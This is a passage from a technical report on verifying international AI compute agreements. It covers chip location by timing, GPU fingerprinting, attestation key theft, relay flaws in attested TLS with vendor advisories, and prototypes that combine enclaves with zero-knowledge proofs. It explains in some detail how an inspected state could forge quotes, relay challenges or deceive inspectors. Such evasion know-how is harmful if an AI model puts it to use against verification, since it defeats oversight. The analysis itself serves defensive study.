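2. The verifier sends a random bit and starts its clock. The prover replies with the next bit of the first string if it received 0, or of the second string if it received 1. They repeat this n times.
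3. The verifier accepts if every bit is correct and arrives within t_max + 2d_max/c, where t_max is the prover's processing time and d_max the greatest permitted distance.

An attacker who forwards each bit to a distant prover answers too late, but it can question the prover in advance with guessed challenges. It guesses the challenge correctly half the time and then knows the answer. Otherwise it has to guess the answer, so it passes a round with probability 3/4 and all 64 rounds with probability of about one in 100 million.

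Attestation hardware is poorly suited to measuring proximity. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) reports that signing times vary far too much for protocols that tolerate errors of only a few nanoseconds, and that ordinary devices lack the precise radios these protocols need. *Time, Computational Complexity, and Probability in the Analysis of Distance-Bounding Protocols* (2017) notes that a radio signal travels 30 centimetres in one nanosecond, so even the time between ticks of the verifier's clock can let a distant prover pass.

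Distance also does not identify a chip, because in a hall with thousands of genuine GPUs, a timely reply could come from any of them. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes earlier work that therefore uses ordinary remote attestation to show that a genuine module exists, and a separate "residence" check to show that the module is in the particular machine.

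ProximiTEE, by Dhar and colleagues, attaches a trusted device, such as a smart USB stick, to the machine. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* describes the device as a proxy that lets a remote verifier detect a cuckoo attack on an SGX enclave. The approach resembles Parno's wired port, and someone the verifier trusts still has to plug the device in and make sure it stays there.

*simTPM* (2019), a TPM design for mobile devices, uses timing in the other direction. The security chip times the phone's earliest boot code to make sure that the measurements it receives come from the same phone. After timing the code 30 times, *simTPM* considered a threshold of 721 microseconds. In that time, light could travel to a point 108 kilometres away and back, so the test relies mainly on the attacker being unable to compute the reply faster than the phone.

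### Timing a TPM with a smart card

*Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink, Sherman and colleagues, 2011) tried to detect a distant TPM despite its slow signatures. In its scenario, an attacker has stolen a public kiosk and replaced it with an imposter. The user's smart card stores the public key of the kiosk's TPM, so the imposter has to forward every challenge to the stolen machine. The card requests a long series of quotes, with a signed reading of the TPM's clock before and after. It then compares the total time with a measurement made earlier under clean conditions.

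Fink and colleagues tested the two halves of this exchange separately. They ran several hundred series of 200 quotes on an STMicroelectronics TPM in a Dell desktop, and 1,600 series of 200 messages with smart cards. A series of quotes took about 148.8 seconds, or 0.74 seconds per quote. At the 95 percent confidence limit, a series could run only 0.82 milliseconds over the expected time before the card would flag a possible attack. Each series transfers about 1.5 megabytes, so the attacker would need a link of at least 14.8 gigabits per second to stay within this margin. At the time, this ruled out wireless links, and an inspection of the kiosk would reveal a cable.

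The calculation accounts for the link's capacity but not the signal's travel time. The margin over 200 quotes is 4.1 microseconds per quote. Even with unlimited capacity, the fibre to the stolen kiosk could be no longer than about 400 metres, so the test is stricter in this respect than Fink and colleagues claimed.

Its error rates are less encouraging. A 95 percent limit rejects one honest series in twenty by design. The timings also fell into clusters 4 milliseconds apart, probably because of operating system interrupts, and the margin reflects only the largest cluster. Of the roughly 400 series in the published summary, 351 are in that cluster and 45 in the next, so about one honest series in nine would fail for this reason alone. If the card also accepted timings in the second cluster, a link of 2.5 gigabits per second would be enough, and over a faster link the kiosk could be 2.4 kilometres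 away.

The smart-card timings formed groups 0.6 seconds apart, more than 700 times the margin. If a single card can fall into either group, the test will not work. Fink and colleagues did not test the whole path from card to TPM. They expected false alarms but left the rate for later work.

### Locating AI chips by network delay

Most proposals for locating AI chips measure network delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a method in which servers at known locations, called landmarks, send challenges to the chip. The response times give the chip's distance from each landmark, and these distances are combined to estimate its position. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so one millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most 100 kilometres of fibre between the landmark and the chip. *Mechanisms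 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the precision as relatively low. It may be enough to tell which country a chip is in, but state B needs to know which building.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports tests on rented machines. If the shortest round trip to a landmark takes ρ, the machine must lie within a circle of radius

r = ½ · ρ · ⅔c

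around it. In one test, a machine said to be in Sofia contacted 48 landmarks. Thirty answered, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. Measuring in the reverse direction, in a test of a machine with an NVIDIA B200 GPU, gave a much tighter result. RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measurement probes, timed that machine from 169 places. One probe reported a physically impossible time, and the analysis discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. A machine with an older V100 GPU, whose nearest probe was farther away, came out within 270 kilometres of its declared site.

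Nobody tried to cheat in these tests, and the timed replies came from an open network port on the host, without involving the GPU. The paper also fingerprints the GPU by mapping its memory delays, and argues that a stand-in could not reproduce the map. But the probes did not time the fingerprint, so a host at the claimed site could answer them and pass the fingerprinting program to a GPU elsewhere. The operator can also add delay, which enlarges the circles, so a long delay does not show that a chip is far away.

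Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) propose in *5G CATS* putting a 5G radio inside the GPU's package to keep the host out of the measurement. The chip would compute only while it kept answering challenges in time. They have not built such a chip, and their results come from simulations of one chip on an otherwise idle cell, with 20 cells and 1,000 challenges in each.

The verifier has to accept slow honest replies, and this gives an attacker room to forward challenges. If T is the acceptance threshold and T_min the fastest honest reply, the longest relay that can stay hidden is about

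d_hide = c_f (T − T_min)/2

where c_f is the speed of light in fibre. Rajaraman and colleagues set T so that 99.9 percent of honest replies pass. On an ordinary 5G cell, the difference between T and T_min was 39.28 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of 3,928 kilometres. With settings for low delay it fell to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. In that configuration the verifier rejected 1 percent of replies relayed over 50 kilometres, 27 percent over 150 kilometres and all of them from 300 kilometres. On the ordinary cell, it rejected only 0.4 percent at 1,000 kilometres.

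A threshold of this kind also rejects one honest reply in a thousand. If the chips had erased their keys after a single failure, as an earlier design requires, 11 of the 20 honest chips would have locked themselves permanently within 1,000 challenges. Rajaraman and colleagues instead pause a chip until it next passes, and flag it if it fails 9 of its last 1,000 challenges. In a replay of the simulated timings, this rule flagged none of the honest chips, 14 of the 20 chips relayed over 50 kilometres, and all 20 at 100 kilometres. They set and tested the threshold on the same timings, so the rule might do worse on new ones.

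The design suits state B poorly. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open how to measure T without interference from the chip's owner, who could slow the replies during calibration to get a looser threshold. The radio settings matter as much, since a longer time slot raised the hidden distance from 260 to 973 kilometres. Rajaraman and colleagues also assume that a licensed carrier, independent of the owner, runs the base station, but a state that owns the chips can also control the carriers on its territory.

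### Fingerprints instead of keys

If chips sign their replies, anyone with a stolen key can reply from a different location. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising the chip by small manufacturing differences. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increment a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. The order also depends on a seed chosen by the verifier. Before a chip leaves the factory, the verifier records its results for many secret seeds, then uses each seed only once in later checks.

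Tee and Happel ran the program 10 times with each of 2 seeds on each of 24 rented NVIDIA H200 GPUs (480 runs). They used 8 runs per chip and seed for registration and 2 for checking. A single run identified the right chip in 98.8 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5). With the better of two runs, the rate was 100 percent (98.5 to 100). Because the chips were all the same model, this result is stronger evidence than the comparison in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, which distinguished two chips of different models. Tee and Happel have not tested whether the fingerprints stay the same over time, at other temperatures or after transport.

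Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, long enough for light to travel to the Moon and back, so the distance estimate depends entirely on how fast an attacker could run the program. Making it 1 percent faster, for example by overclocking the GPU, saves 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 kilometres of fibre. Tee and Happel acknowledge this threat and leave it to future tests by people who try to defeat the program. The fingerprint also cannot replace a quote. It can show that a particular chip is responding, but it has no field for a binder, so it cannot show which data the chip handled.

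*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes attaching secure processors to AI chips, notes that timing can be very precise when the landmark is very close to the chip. B could therefore ask to put its own landmark inside the data centre. The proposal also lets the chip do the timing itself and report only that it is in a permitted area, which might be easier for A to accept. It adds that better physical protection of the identity key would make any such check much more trustworthy.

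| Test | Attacker with faster hardware or links | Attacker with a stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Series of TPM quotes | Fast links leave only the travel time, about 400 metres of fibre | Signs locally, with any clock reading |
| Trusted device attached to the server | Gains little if each exchange is short | Runs a fake enclave on that server, so replies arrive on time |
| Signed replies over a network | Radio links through air carry signals up to 50 percent farther than fibre in the same time | Places a decoy near the landmark |
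| 5G radio in the GPU package | Gains the same on the relay path | Uses a decoy radio at the approved site |
| GPU fingerprint | Gains 2,900 kilometres for each 1 percent of speed | Gains nothing, and has to simulate the chip |

### What physical attacks have obtained

In 2025, two research groups disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, practical attacks on server TEEs that require physical access to the machine's memory. The attacks threaten TEEs in current servers, and TEE.fail worked on machines with DDR5 memory. According to *TEE Anchor*, the attacks expose the contents of protected memory. On Intel's SGX and TDX platforms, that memory also holds the attestation key, so an attacker can copy the key and forge quotes.

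The weakness comes from how processors encrypt memory, and fixing it requires new hardware. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. According to *TEE Anchor*, waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic as of 2026.

Manufacturers' protections have so far not covered attackers inside the data centre. Tee and Happel cite a 2025 white paper in which NVIDIA says its Confidential Computing is not designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. As a countermeasure, Intel has proposed a way for owners to vouch for their machines.

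### Why a stolen key defeats every binder

With the attestation key AK of a listed chip, A could sign the value that the bound check expects. The same holds for any other binder, which in general has the form

d = β(v)

Here d is the report data field, β is the formula for the binder, and v stands for the inputs to β, such as a nonce, a connection's exporter value or the statement x of a proof. B must know v to check the field. A also knows v, because each value reached A from B, belongs to the connection that A shares with B, or came from A.

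With a stolen AK, A can compute β(v) and sign it together with the approved measurement. The forged quote passes for every choice of β, regardless of how much of the connection or the proof the binder covers or whether outsiders can compute it.

But A cannot choose the manufacturer's certificate. The certificate links the stolen key to the chip it came from, so a key from an unlisted chip does not help A against a verifier who has a list of chips. Several proposals rely on this.

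### Endorsing the machine

In *TEE Anchor*, an organisation signs certificates for the machines it manages. Each certificate contains the chip's permanent identifier, which also appears in the quote or in the manufacturer's certificates. The verifier checks the quote as usual and then checks that the two identifiers match. A forged quote from an attacker's own machine fails because the organisation has not endorsed that machine's identifier.

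The tool adds little delay. Over at least 200 repetitions, the extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds for TDX, a third more than the ordinary check, and 5.5 milliseconds for SGX. Issuing a certificate took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. The tool also supports AMD's confidential VMs and Arm's forthcoming design, though its developer could test the Arm support only on an emulator.

Two details of *TEE Anchor* are useful for B's own list. It uses the chip's identifier instead of its attestation key because the key changes with every update of the trusted firmware, and B would have to renew a list of keys each time. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate itself, without waiting for the manufacturer to react to a compromised machine.

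AMD and Intel have narrower versions. AMD can derive an attestation key for a registered cloud company, so that a quote shows which company runs the machine. Intel's version lets any owner sign a certificate for their own machines, but works only with Intel's TEEs.

None of this protects against the organisation itself. *TEE Anchor* assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the endorsed machines, and it relies on the organisation to secure the site. This is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. But if state A endorses its own machines, state B learns only that A claims them.

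The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, spreads this trust over several parties. It maintains a signed, append-only registry that links chip identifiers to physical locations. Before adding a machine, the alliance requires costly evidence, such as members witnessing the machine in person and radio tags that reveal tampering. A majority of members must approve each addition. *TEE Anchor* counts these costs as a disadvantage, but the requirements are closer to what two rival states need, since neither would accept a registry run by the other alone. However, the registry describes a machine only at the time of the visit, and someone could extract its key later.

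Data centre execution assurance, the proposal from the earlier *Proof of Cloud* paper, links the quote to a TPM that sits outside the TEE and that the cloud company has certified. An attacker then needs a matching TPM as well as a stolen attestation key. *TEE Anchor* points out that this adds the TPM's own weaknesses, including a known attack that needs no physical access. It also cites delays of about 550 milliseconds for a quote from a physical TPM and 300 for a virtual one. These delays hardly matter in a training run that lasts weeks. The greater problem is again that A or one of its suppliers would be certifying the TPM.

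### Checking that two components share a machine

*PRA-TLS* addresses a smaller question, whether two pieces of attestation evidence come from the same computer. It concerns an application outside an enclave that calls the enclave. A malicious application could obtain valid evidence about its own state from a second, clean machine. The protocol prevents this with a key that the processor derives from its own secrets and the identity of the enclave's developer:

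1. The remote verifier sends a nonce, which the application's enclave passes to a trusted background program.
2. The background program measures the application and has the machine's TPM sign a report that covers the nonce.
3. A second enclave, which works for the background program, derives the key and encrypts the nonce with it.
4. The application's enclave derives the key as well and checks that the encrypted nonce matches. On another machine the derived key would be different, so the check would fail.

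The developers analysed the protocol with Tamarin, and it met all their goals, including resistance to relay attacks. In their prototype, the median connection time was 1,301 milliseconds, compared with 2.758 milliseconds for ordinary TLS. Creating a new RSA key took about 171 milliseconds of the prototype's time.

The same check could show B that the software that commits to the data runs on the same machine as a separate program that monitors the server. It does not show where the machine is, and it offers little protection once the attestation key has been stolen. The comparison in step 4 happens inside the application's enclave, and the verifier trusts the result only because of the enclave's quote. With a stolen key, A could forge that quote, skip the comparison and attach a TPM report from any suitable machine that B has already registered. The analysis also assumes that nobody moves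 the TPM to another computer.

### When the state under inspection owns the chips

In the endorsement schemes and the 5G design, someone other than the attacker controls the hardware or the site. State A controls both, so B should assume that A can extract a key and ask how much A would gain by doing so.

A forged quote carries the identity of one platform. If B challenges all the platforms on its list at unpredictable times, A needs a separate stolen key for each server that it wants to use for something else. Hiding a large training run would therefore require extracting keys from hundreds or thousands of servers. Seals on the server cases would make extraction riskier for A, provided that inspectors return often enough to find the broken ones. Once A has the keys, timing the responses adds almost no protection, because A can run the forging program in the declared building.

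Keys might also be stolen before the first visit. *TEE Anchor* suggests that an organisation reset a machine's stored platform secrets when it installs the machine. B could ask for this to be done in the inspector's presence. The reset would help only if B could afterwards tell old keys from new ones, for instance by recording the certificate the machine receives after the reset.

Inspectors can also be deceived during the visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that they smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet and test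 that the equipment works. For B, this would mean obtaining a fresh quote from every machine during the visit and recording the chip identifier from the quote instead of from a label.

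## Binding failures found in deployed systems

In most of the binding failures that companies have reported in their own products since March 2026, the chips worked and the quotes were genuine, but the verifier accepted a quote that did not belong to its connection. These failures are simpler than the theft of an attestation key, which defeats every binder.

### What Cocos AI put in the report data field

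Cocos AI is a platform on which several parties run joint computations on private data inside confidential VMs. Each command from a client opens a new attested TLS connection to an agent, a program inside the VM. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, the developers' own account, describe the handshake as it worked until early 2026:

1. The client generates a 64-byte nonce and writes it into the part of the ClientHello that normally names the website it wants.
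2. The agent generates a new key pair for this connection and computes d = SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce).
3. The chip signs a report with d in the report data field.
4. The agent puts the report into its TLS certificate and sends it.
5. The client recomputes d from its own nonce and the public key in the certificate. It then checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the measurements and firmware version with a policy file, which can also name the chip it expects.

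The client turns off the TLS library's usual certificate check and relies on this procedure instead. In one mode, the agent signs its own certificate and the client accepts it without any outside authority. Miladinovic and colleagues concede that a bug in the custom code would leave a connection in this mode with no check.

The field holds a nonce and the server's public key, the sixth of the seven binders in the ProVerif study, so an attacker with the agent's private key can relay the quote. The attacker can read the traffic because it chose one of the two key shares. Miladinovic and colleagues describe the attacker as decrypting the traffic with the stolen key, but TLS 1.3 uses that key only for signing.

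The attack also has to be fast. The agent generates its key after the nonce arrives, and the quote covers both, so an attacker cannot steal the key in advance and must extract it while the client waits for an answer. Predicting the key would be easier than extracting it if the VM repeated its "random" numbers, for instance after someone copied it or rolled it back to an earlier state. Sardar and colleagues count such repetition as a form of key leakage.

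### Disclosure and the argument about severity

Sardar and colleagues say they first reported the problem to the vendor on 7 October 2025. The vendor acknowledged the report on 14 December, and the researchers informed the IETF on 11 January 2026. Cocos AI announced the problem publicly on 27 February and issued a security advisory on 23 March. CVE-2026-33697 followed on 26 March, 170 days after the first report.

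According to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. The developers redesigned their attested TLS in version 0.7.0, but the flaw remained. No patch existed when the entry was published. The entry lists measures that reduce the risk, such as current firmware, strict policies and certificates issued by a certificate authority on both sides, but no complete workaround.

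Public records are inconsistent about whether version 0.8.2 is affected. The description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) includes it, but the field that automatic tools read covers only earlier versions. A company that relied on such a tool could have concluded that 0.8.2 was safe. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), which tracks changes to the record, shows a range added on 10 April that covers all versions before 0.9.0.

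They also differ on severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. Cocos AI's advisory gave this flaw 7.8, and the CVE record gave it 7.5. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the 7.5 is based on a complex attack that requires local access and some privileges, and that harms components beyond the vulnerable one if it succeeds. CVEFeed's entry for 10 April differs only on the last point. Under the standard formula, that lowers the score to 6.3, which is medium instead of high.

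Miladinovic and colleagues accepted the analysis but argued that the protocol is secure as long as the private key stays inside the TEE, and that an attacker would have to both break the VM's memory isolation and intercept the connection. They still agreed that a design should not depend on one assumption.

Sardar and colleagues compare the 7.5 with lower scores for attacks on the hardware itself, such as 5.3 for BadRAM and 2.5 for TDXdown, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is not very informative, because an attacker would first need something like those hardware attacks to get the key. NVD lists physical access, side channels and transient execution attacks (which exploit work a processor does speculatively) as ways to get it.

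### The repair in version 0.9.0

Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe a new protocol that attests after the handshake. The client and the agent first complete an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection. The client then sends its nonce over that connection, and the agent has the chip sign

d = Hash(public key ‖ TLS-Exporter(label, nonce))

The binder has the same form as in Sardar's post-handshake design, so a relay attack fails even if the attacker has the agent's private key. The new version also no longer uses the website-name field for the nonce.

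Oina and Miladinovic claim that this ties the quote to the handshake keys, the second of the three binding levels. They probably understate the binding, because an exporter binder should reach the third level as long as the client sends nothing confidential before checking the quote.

The two developers call the new connection "formally bound" but report no formal analysis of it, although the earlier account described plans for one before deployment. The same release moves attestation into a separate service. An attacker who holds the agent's key and can get values of their choice signed still defeats an exporter binder, so the guarantee depends on which programs may request reports from that service.

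### Edgeless Systems, Privasys and the reference implementation

Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product for running containers (packaged applications) in confidential VMs, also signed a hash of a nonce and the server's public key. So did the proof-of-concept implementation from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes confidential computing. The consortium's implementation was declared vulnerable on 17 July 2026 and archived five days later. An early IETF draft for attesting during the handshake was withdrawn on 23 July.

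The vendors published these advisories, which Sardar and colleagues list with titles, dates and scores:

| Vendor | Date in 2026 | Fault | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | 23 March | Relay with an extracted TLS key | 7.8 |
| Edgeless Systems | 29 July | Relay | 7.4 |
| Cocos AI | 16 August | Quote tied to the wrong session on Intel TDX | 9.1 |
| Cocos AI | 16 August | Empty or missing report data accepted on AMD | 9.1 |
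| Edgeless Systems | 24 August | Policies miss some substitutions of software images | 9.0–10.0 |
| Privasys | 3 September | Quotes not tied to the TLS session (five advisories) | 7.4 each |
| Privasys | 6 September | Diversion | 7.4 |
| Privasys | 6 September | Change between check and use | 6.3 |

Privasys, which builds software for enclaves, acknowledged the relay flaw in its versions of two TLS libraries on 9 and 10 July. It published the advisories on 3 September. A day later, it archived the early-attestation code in both libraries and moved to attestation after the handshake. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast vulnerable.

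A verifier that accepts an empty report data field has skipped the last check on Intel's list, which compares the field with the expected value. An attacker then needs no TLS key, because any genuine quote with the right measurements would pass, whichever connection it came from and whichever binder the protocol specifies. This may be why the fault scores higher than the original relay.

Judging by its title, the most severe entry concerns the policies Contrast generates to decide which software images may run. It therefore belongs to the measurement side of attestation and has little to do with connections. Moving attestation to after the handshake would not repair it, so at least this entry is not evidence against early attestation, although Sardar and colleagues present the whole list that way.

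The paper lists 14 published entries, but three are the same Cocos AI flaw in different registers and five describe one fault in five Privasys components, which leaves eight distinct faults at three vendors. According to the paper, 26 more entries are expected, with scores that are its own preliminary estimates.

The advisories are good evidence that competent designers make this mistake, because several teams arrived at the same binder. They reveal little about how common it is across the industry. Sardar helped find every flaw listed, so the list reflects where one group of researchers has looked. The researchers suspect that closed-source products are worse, since outsiders cannot easily review them, but nobody has published the data to test this.

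It is even harder to tell whether attackers have exploited these failures. Neither the advisories' titles nor the CVE description mentions an attack on real users. Sardar and colleagues have withheld their exploit code and state that they took no data from any live system. A real relay attack would leave few traces, because the client sees a valid quote and the attacker can forward requests to the genuine service, which answers correctly.

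### The dispute over Meta's Private Processing

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp in confidential VMs. Sardar and colleagues reported in July 2026 that it put only the client's TLS random number in the report data field. In the ProVerif study, a relay attack defeated this binder without a leaked key. By September, Sardar and colleagues listed an updated Meta specification that uses a nonce and the server's public key, as Contrast does. If Meta has deployed this version, a relay attack requires the server's private key.

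The researchers still count Meta's system as vulnerable, and the trade outlet SC Media UK named it among the affected products. Their list contains no advisory from Meta, so the public case rests on their reading of Meta's specification, without the vendor confirmation that exists for Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys.

The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Private Processing in 2025 without finding the relay attack. Its reviewers did not use formal methods, and both Sardar's group and the Cocos AI developers cite the review as an argument for tools such as ProVerif. The review is therefore weak evidence that the design resists relay attacks. It was not necessarily careless, since whether the reviewers could have found the attack depends on which leaked keys they were asked to consider.

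Miladinovic and colleagues add that Meta's original binder lacked freshness. This criticism is hard to follow, because a TLS client picks a new random number for each connection and would notice an old quote if it compared that number with the report data field.

### Binding the live key share from outside the TLS library

Cocos AI could rewrite its protocol because it controls both ends of the connection. Many services cannot easily change their TLS library or applications. TLSLatch, the prototype from *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, is designed for them.

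Its developers start from the attacker's goal. The client accepts a substitute endpoint and sends it a request, the attacker reads the request, and the genuine service answers so that nothing looks wrong. The developers distinguish the credential that identifies the service, such as the private key behind its certificate, from the secret that the quote attests to and that lets its holder receive the data. The attacker may have to steal both, but if one key serves both purposes, as in Cocos AI's old design, stealing that key is enough.

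TLSLatch separates them by having the chip sign a hash of the server's current key share:

b = H(server role, group, g^y)

The secret exponent y exists for only one connection and has nothing to do with the certificate. A stolen certificate key therefore gains an attacker no more here than against the binder made from both hello messages. Two programs outside the TLS library enforce this:

- On the server, an observer inside the confidential VM watches outgoing network packets, matches each ServerHello to the local connection that sent it, and requests a report on that key share. It does not accept key shares that a caller supplies.
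- On the client, a gate holds back data until the quote passes. It then steps aside, and the connection runs as ordinary TLS.

Because the observer refuses supplied values, an attacker with a leaked key cannot get the TEE to sign a value the attacker chooses, as is still possible with the other binders. This protection depends on the measured software. The proof assumes that the VM's kernel, TLS library and observer are correct and that the key share's secret never leaves the VM. The proof was done by hand, and the evaluation measured speed but did not attempt an attack.

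In the tests, the server ran in a confidential VM on Hygon CSV, a Chinese counterpart to AMD's and Intel's confidential computing technology. A 1-kilobyte request took 6.09 milliseconds from a Linux client, 13.04 from Windows and 10.53 from macOS, which was 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds longer than plain TLS. For 64 megabytes, the overhead was only 4.6 percent on Linux, 1.7 percent on Windows and 0.4 percent on macOS, because the gate stops handling the data after the check.

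The chip is the bottleneck. Each report takes about 3.4 milliseconds to generate, which allows just under 300 connections per second if the chip produces one at a time. With 64 simultaneous requests, TLSLatch handled 271 connections per second. A design that builds the same kind of binding into the TLS library reached 291, so staying outside the library reduced throughput by only about 7%. These results may not carry over to other hardware. The Intel machine in Rudy's test took far longer to deliver a quote, and a client gate would hold back data for all of that time.

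A batch mode avoids the limit by attesting many connections with one report every five seconds. The server reached 2,894 requests per second in this mode, 94 percent of the rate for plain TLS. But the client sends its data before the check, and the oldest connection in a batch waited more than four seconds for confirmation. State B could use this mode to detect a substitution afterwards, but not to send the chip a secret such as a decryption key.

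The guarantee also does not cover connections that resume an earlier session, and it is not renewed while a connection stays open. During a training run of several weeks, B would have to reconnect for each new check.

*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) proposes a different order, in which a verifier attests each enclave first, gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and builds the connection from that secret. An impostor would then lack the secret needed to authenticate. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, a security company that sells this approach, and the argument has two weaknesses.

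Delivering the secret to the enclave again requires a key that the quote covers, so the verifier faces the same binding problem at this earlier step. Van Lare also assumes that the impostor cannot attest, but in a diversion attack it can.

### Public cases on the proof side

None of these advisories involves a zero-knowledge proof, and there is no well-known public case in which someone substituted data between an attested environment and a proof. This is only weak evidence of safety, since few deployed systems combine the two. Such failures are most likely to be found in rollups, which process transactions off the main blockchain and post the results to it. Some rollups accept an SGX attestation together with a proof for the same block. They are exposed to substitution if the contract that checks both does not confirm that they refer to the same block.

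Proof systems have also had flaws caused by leaving data out of a hash. In April 2022, Trail of Bits disclosed a family of these flaws that it named Frozen Heart. Several software libraries, including some for the widely used PlonK proof system, left the public inputs out of the hash used to compute the Fiat–Shamir challenge. A cheating prover could fix the rest of the proof, learn the challenge, and then solve for public inputs that made the verification succeed. The verifier would accept a false statement, although the underlying mathematics was sound.

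In the PlonK case, the forged input is the solution to an equation and looks like a random number. It would be useless as an account balance, for example, but it could pass for a commitment, which also looks random. If A's proof system had this flaw, A could present a proof about final weights that do not exist.

The bound check would catch this particular forgery, because the approved software signs only commitments it computed from data in its memory, and A cannot make the forged value match one of them.

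In May 2025, the Solana Foundation disclosed a similar omission in a program that verified proofs about confidential token transfers on the Solana blockchain. The program had left some components of the proof out of the hash, so an attacker could have forged proofs to create unlimited amounts of the affected tokens. The flaw was reported in April, and the network's operators installed a fix within days. The foundation knew of no exploitation.

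## Measured systems that combine attestation with proofs

The evidence on how well attestation and proofs work together comes mainly from prototypes. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no implementation that made an AI pipeline verifiable from the raw data to the model's answers. Several groups have since built and timed parts of such a pipeline. State B would want to know what resources each prototype takes to run and whether its joining value would pass the bound check, which needs the code, the inputs, the output and the session.

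### Enclaves and proofs that check each other

Castillo, Heiss and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Compute Units*, built a chain of computations in which each link runs either in an enclave or in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM). A zkVM runs an ordinary compiled program and produces a proof that it ran correctly, so nobody has to translate the program into equations by hand. The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and the RISC Zero zkVM on a rented server with 16 virtual processors. Its task was federated learning, in which several organisations each train a model on their own data and an aggregator averages the results. The chain works like this:

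1. At setup, the operator of an enclave publishes its attestation and a public key in a registry on a blockchain. The operator of a zkVM publishes an image ID, a hash of the program's starting memory that serves the same purpose as a measurement.
2. Each link checks the evidence from the previous link before it uses that link's output.
3. It runs its program and commits to its private inputs.
4. An enclave signs the output and the commitment with its private key. A zkVM produces a proof that includes the output and the image ID.

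A zkVM that follows an enclave verifies the enclave's signature inside its own proof, and an enclave that follows a zkVM verifies the zkVM's proof inside protected memory. Castillo and colleagues ran all the combinations using a small neural network with two hidden layers, 20 to 10,240 rows of training data, and 2 to 800 participating models.

Attestation took about 0.01 seconds. With fewer than about 2,400 rows, checking the previous link's evidence could take longer than the training. The zkVM was several orders of magnitude slower than the enclave, and its overhead rose steeply beyond 320 rows. Checks were faster when both links used the same technology. Any container that made or checked zkVM proofs was about 6.4 gigabytes, compared with 1.8 gigabytes for an enclave that only checked other enclaves. A larger container probably gives B more software to review, because the measurement of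 an enclave that checks proofs also covers the proof-checking code.

The signature covers the output, the commitment to the private inputs and, through the registered key, the code. It does not cover external inputs, such as the shared model a participant starts from. The program checks that this model came from a registered link, but a later verifier cannot tell from the signature which model it was. There is also no session value, so a participant could start from a genuine model of an earlier round and pass every check unless the program compared round numbers.

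The mixed chain is also no more secure than the enclaves in it. When a zkVM follows an enclave, the proof shows only that the signature on the trained model is valid, not that the model was trained correctly. Anyone who steals the enclave's private key can insert any model, and every later link will accept it.

### Verifying a hardware signature inside a proof

Checking a TDX quote outside a proof takes about 14 milliseconds, judging by the measurements in *TEE Anchor*. Producing the evidence takes longer. In *EnclaveX*, a combined attestation of a TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H200 GPU took 1.16 seconds on average.

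The same signature check becomes a long computation inside a proof. Intel's and AMD's chips sign with elliptic curves whose arithmetic uses a different prime from that of most proof systems, so the prover has to imitate each large multiplication with many small ones. Published circuits need on the order of a million multiplications for one signature on a 256-bit curve, far more than the thousand to ten thousand that Backes and colleagues estimated. An Intel quote involves at least three signatures, counting the certificates behind the attestation key, so checking it takes a few million multiplications. A server should be able to prove these within minutes.

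Such a proof is practical for one quote but not for a stream of small messages. Castillo and colleagues reduce the work by checking the attestation when the enclave registers, so each later proof contains only one signature check for each enclave output it uses. B could do the same by checking a quote once in the ordinary way and recording the public key it covers. If A wants to hide which chip signed, at least one proof has to include the full certificate chain.

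### Recording a training run and repeating samples of it

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, replace the proof with a second run in an enclave. Their system, AFTUNE, lets a customer check that a cloud company fine-tuned a model as agreed, meaning that it trained an existing model further on the customer's data. The customer never sees the weights. AFTUNE works in four steps:

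1. The company trains on ordinary GPUs. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model over a few training steps.
2. At the edges of each block, the GPU hashes the values that pass between layers, the weights and the optimiser's internal state. It uses BLAKE3, a fast standard hash function. The company sends the hashes to the customer and stores the data behind them.
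3. Afterwards the customer picks blocks at random, which the company could not have predicted when it sent the hashes.
4. An attested enclave loads each chosen block, checks the stored data against the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

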